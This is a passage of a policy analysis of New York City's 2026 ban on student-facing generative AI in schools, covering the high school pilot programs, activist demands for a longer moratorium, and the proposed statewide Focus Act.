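The city's first AI guidelines, released in March, restricted nothing, according to *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026), an analysis for the civic technology group BetaNYC. The AI Moratorium Coalition rejected the guidelines the day they came out. Its press release (AI Moratorium Coalition, 2026) listed among its members the technology committee of the city's Democratic Socialists of America, Mayor Mamdani's political organization. In June, 29 of the 51 City Council members complained to Mamdani that the guidance had not sufficiently involved parents and teachers or addressed student privacy (GovTech, *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption*, 2026).

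On September 2, eight days before the start of school, Mamdani and Schools Chancellor Kamar Samuels announced a ban on "student-facing" generative AI, meaning tools that students use themselves, for the 2026–27 school year. The ban applies from 2-K, the city's program for two-year-olds, through eighth grade. It affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the school system, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026).

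The ban has exceptions for students with disabilities and students learning English. Hidalgo also lists e-books, coding software and some assessments as exempt, but New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* lists them as exceptions to new limits on screen time, not to the AI ban. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons and handle administrative work, but not to grade students, monitor their behavior or decide whether they move up a grade.

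Companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, are banned in every grade, including high school. Hidalgo reports that the city also blocks general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude at every level.

Mamdani explained his reasons at the press conference, saying he had "yet to see a study" showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit (transcript, NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference*, 2026). That exception would include Google's trial of Guided Learning with seventh and eighth graders in Sierra Leone.

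The city announced the ban before it had worked out how to apply it. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that day that officials said they were disabling AI features in 38 programs but did not name them, explain how they would enforce the ban, or say how much AI in a product would be too much. Hidalgo's list of discontinued or altered programs includes Amira, the AI reading tutor in the New Mexico story on AIM's reading list, and the city had already made that change when the organizers cited Amira as a warning.

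### The high school pilots

High school students will take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and where it goes wrong. Up to 50,000 of them, roughly one in six, may also use one of five AI tools in class:

- Quill gives students practice in close reading and in supporting claims with evidence, for 15 minutes a week.
- Edia coaches them through math problems step by step, for 20 minutes a week, and never as homework.
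- Brisk Teaching provides guided practice on texts or videos that the teacher has chosen.
- Playlab lets students work with AI applications made for a particular assignment and examine the output for bias.
- Intel AI-Ready Schools has students spend one period a week for a semester developing AI solutions to problems in their communities.

Any high school may apply, and the city reviews each application. At most five classes per school may take part, a trained educator must supervise them, and each student may join only one pilot. The sessions are short and supervised, unlike the open-ended chat that Emma's family blames for her crisis.

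AIM has good reason to doubt that these pilots will show whether the tools work. According to the city's policy page, a "limited evaluation plan" is still being developed, and the city wants recommendations by April 2027. In mid-November, Pak described the mayor as still planning the pilots. If they start in the winter, there will be only a few months of results by April. Unless the evaluation includes similar classes without the tools, it may show whether teachers liked the tools but not whether students learned more.

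The pilots also fit poorly with the idea that families should decide. New York City Public Schools promises to notify the families of participating students, but its policy page doesn't mention a right to refuse.

AIM's invitation calls Google "the funder behind several of the pilots", but this is unconfirmed. The city's announcement doesn't say who is paying for the pilots, and one bears the name of a different company, the chipmaker Intel. Google's charitable arm chose Quill, a nonprofit, for a grant in 2019, but that doesn't show that Google is funding Quill's New York pilot or any of the others.

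### Mamdani's words on a sign

Mamdani responded to Google on November 3, the day it announced the new policy. In a post, he accused the company of using monopoly power and wrote, "No corporation should have the power to dictate how we teach our children." He added that schools were there for their students, "not to grow the profit margins of Big Tech," Gould reports. At the rally, a coalition member held up a sign with the first quotation.

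The sign praised the mayor and reminded him of what he had said. Pak wrote beneath the photograph that New Yorkers should make sure the mayor "lives up to" his words, by which Pak meant canceling the pilots.

Read literally, the mayor's sentence doesn't commit him to ending the pilots. He objected to a company making the decision, and the city chose these pilots itself. The protesters would have a much stronger case if Google had paid for several of them, so the funding claim needs better evidence than a sentence in an invitation. No published report describes Mamdani agreeing to cancel the pilots.

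### The AI still in students' searches

The organizers also claimed that every city student's Google account included AI Mode and AI Overviews. If so, the ban still left every student with access to these AI tools.

The protesters were right about AI Overviews. Five days before the rally, Nicole Brownstein, a spokesperson for the city's schools, told Gould that the summaries still appeared in search results and that the city had asked Google to disable them. But she said the city had already disabled AI Mode and the Gemini chatbot on Chromebooks issued to students.

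Brownstein's answer was about laptops, so it doesn't fully refute AIM's claim about AI Mode, which was about accounts. About 500,000 of the school system's 1.3 million Chromebooks are assigned to students, and the rest are kept in schools. Her statement may not cover the ones kept in schools, and it doesn't address students who sign in to a school account on a family computer. Clancy's story about her own child could involve either case, or it could date from before the city turned AI Mode off.

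The AI Overviews in students' search results alone put the city at odds with its own policy, which forbids software with student-facing generative AI through eighth grade. The city could have blocked Google Search or hidden the summaries itself. Los Angeles had hidden them by late November, according to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026). New York had instead asked Google for help, which Google's policy was to refuse. On December 1, News 12's *The future of AI in New York's schools* still described the city as clashing with Google over AI in search.

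### One year, two years or five

The city's ban gave AIM part of what it had asked for, a two-year moratorium that would also cover high schools. Haimson's petition, which MORE says has now passed 4,000 signatures, calls for the education department to stop signing new contracts for products or curricula that use AI. It also calls for a pause on existing AI products that students use or that mine their data, even when the AI is built into a curriculum.

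The petition's contract rule would also apply to teachers' tools, which the city's ban does not cover. For example, it would prevent the city from buying a new lesson planner that uses AI.

Supporters of AIM's proposed moratorium wrote in a memo to Mamdani's transition team, *Moratorium on Generative AI in NYC Public Schools*, that the department should use the time to set up rigorous processes for assessing the technology. In their June letter, elected officials also called for a pause until the city had "rigorous guardrails", developed with public and expert input. The letter made an exception for teaching students about AI's risks, according to Bamberger. Families who want their children to understand AI could get some of what they want under a moratorium with that exception, though some may want more than lessons on the risks.

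In *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026), the children's advocacy group Fairplay calls for a much longer halt, of five years without student-facing generative AI from preschool through twelfth grade. Fairplay published the statement on April 16, the day AIM took its own petition and a national letter to City Hall. According to Fairplay's press release, *Pause GenAI in PreK-12 Schools for 5 Years, Orgs and Experts Say* (2026), 120 organizations and 142 experts from the United States and Canada signed the statement.

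| | City's ban | AIM's moratorium | Fairplay's pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | 2-K through 8, with limited use in high school | All grades in city public schools | Preschool through 12 |
| Length | One school year | Two years | Five years |
| What stops | Generative AI that students use | New contracts for products with AI, and current AI products that students use or that mine their data | Generative AI that students use |
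| Work to do meanwhile | An advisory group reports in April 2027 | The city sets up a process for assessing AI | Schools check products against five requirements |

The first requirement in Fairplay's *Pause GenAI* is that a product improve learning without doing students' thinking for them or getting in the way of human relationships. That standard is sensible, and a trial could test it. The second is "absolute safety for students", which no product, with or without AI, could demonstrate, so the pause would never end if officials took it literally.

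AIM put Fairplay's statement on its reading list but asks the city for less. Two years, unlike five, would fit within a mayor's four-year term. On younger children, the coalition and the city are closer than the table suggests, and now differ mainly over whether the ban should last beyond next summer. They disagree more about high schools.

### What the Focus Act would do about AI

A city ban can expire, and it doesn't cover children in Buffalo or Yonkers. In *NYC's New Rules Limiting Tech in Schools Are a Crucial Step*, Senator Gounardes supported the city's policy but said New York needed "comprehensive, statewide regulations". News From The States describes his bill, the Fostering Optimal Classroom Use of Screens Act, as potentially the country's most comprehensive restriction on educational technology.

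Most of the bill concerns screens in general. Schools would not issue devices to students in fifth grade or below. Middle school students would share computers under supervision, and high school students could have their own only if a parent or other caregiver agreed. Taking a laptop home would require separate consent. These consent rules would give families more say than anything in the city's policy does.

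Section 33 of the New York State Senate's *Fostering Optimal Classroom Use of Screens (FOCUS) Act* (2026) would ban schools from giving a student a device with generative AI, an AI companion or conversational AI in its operating system or in an application the device could download or "integrate with". It would allow conversational AI that assists a user with disabilities. Like AIM's moratorium, the ban would cover every grade, but it has no end date.

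Section 33 would probably cover AI Overviews, but its wording could be clearer on this point because students usually reach Google Search through a browser without downloading anything. Under the same section, school devices could show only instructional material and could not let students search for media unrelated to an application's instructional purpose. Even without AI, Google Search would struggle to meet that rule because it finds whatever the user asks for. Protesters who carried signs for the Focus Act and wanted Google to restore the old Search were supporting a bill that might keep the old Search off school laptops.

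The ban applies to devices, so on its own it would not cover a school account used on a family computer. Section 35 might, because it would require companies to register educational software with the state attorney general and let schools offer only registered products. A company would have to attest, among other things, that its product could exclude the prohibited AI features and that at least one independent study had found it improved academic performance. Google's own trials of Guided Learning would probably not count as independent.

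A company would also have to register again after significantly changing a product. Google's addition of Gemini to Classroom in August might well have counted as such a change. If a company knowingly evaded the rules, the attorney general could seek up to $15,000 per violation. That would be a trivial sum for Google unless a court counted each student or device as a separate violation.

The bill would amend a state law to bar companies from using students' personally identifiable information to train AI. New contracts would have to let a school withdraw with 90 days' notice, or immediately if the company broke the rules. Section 36 would update the state's computer science standards to include judging media that AI has created or altered.

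Under the widest exception, in Section 37, the new rules would not stop a school from using technology that is "inherent to the learning objective" of a lesson. A school could argue that a class that builds AI tools, like the Intel pilot, needs AI. That case would be harder to make for Quill and Edia, since students can learn to write an argument or solve an equation without AI. Much would depend on how the state's education commissioner wrote the regulations.

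The text contains drafting errors. Its definition of a school-issued device refers readers to the definition of "media" instead of "internet-enabled device", and it describes conversational AI as systems that "stimulate" human conversation, where the drafters presumably meant "simulate".

Gounardes introduced the bill on August 21 with Senators Bailey and Scarcella-Spanton, and it went to the Senate Rules Committee. The Assembly version, the *Fostering Optimal Classroom Use of Screens (FOCUS) Act* (2026), followed on September 2 at the request of Assemblymember Shrestha and went to the Education Committee. Neither house has voted on the bill. Bills lapse at the end of New York's two-year legislative term, so the sponsors will have to introduce it again in January.

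### Who can grant each demand

The mayor and the chancellor can cancel the pilots or extend the ban without state approval. State law gives the mayor control of the city's schools, including the power to appoint the chancellor and a majority of the Panel for Educational Policy. A new city body, the Technology in Schools Coalition, will advise them. It is unrelated to AIM, and its members include students, parents, educators, union representatives and Samuels of Tech:NYC. The coalition's April report will contain recommendations, but the mayor does not have to follow them.

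The panel's main power is over money, because it votes on education contracts. But a company can change software after the vote, as Google did with Classroom. Naveed Hasan, a panel member, told Gould the city should consider writing limits into its contracts to prevent this. Community Education Councils, like the one Clancy sits on, don't decide citywide AI policy.

Only the legislature and the governor can enact the Focus Act, and the state's education officials have shown little interest in a statewide mandate. In August the state Education Department told Gould that it was preparing statewide guidance on AI and other technology (Gould, 2026, *Make classrooms analog again?*). At an Assembly hearing on December 1, its officials said that districts were best placed to choose their own tools (Clark, 2026, *'Shame on you'*). Robert Carroll, a Brooklyn Democrat with his own bill to ban AI in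 elementary and middle schools, shamed them for this position and asked whether the state should have more than 730 separate policies, one for each district.

Local control is another form of the protesters' principle. It would let New York City keep its ban, but it would also let any district that wanted chatbots in first grade have them. Melinda Person of the state teachers' union, who wants limits that vary by grade, told News 12 that schools were in "the wild west", with companies selling whatever an administrator would buy.

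Critics have mostly questioned the need for any state mandate and have said little in public about the Focus Act's details. One important doubter is Michael Benedetto, who chairs the Assembly Education Committee, which received the bill in September. He didn't say at the hearing what he wanted to do about AI, but he recalled opposing the state's ban on cellphones in schools because he trusted districts to act for themselves. Governor Kathy Hochul, who championed that ban, has praised Mamdani's AI policy. Her office has said only that she will review any bill that passes both houses.

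The Senate will also have a new majority leader, who has great influence over which bills reach a vote, following the death of Andrea Stewart-Cousins. On December 2, lawmakers were still considering whether to have a statewide policy at all, according to *State lawmakers weigh testimony on use of artificial intelligence in schools* (Evans, 2026). If the Focus Act became law in the spring of 2027, it would take effect on August 1, just after the school year covered by the city's ban.
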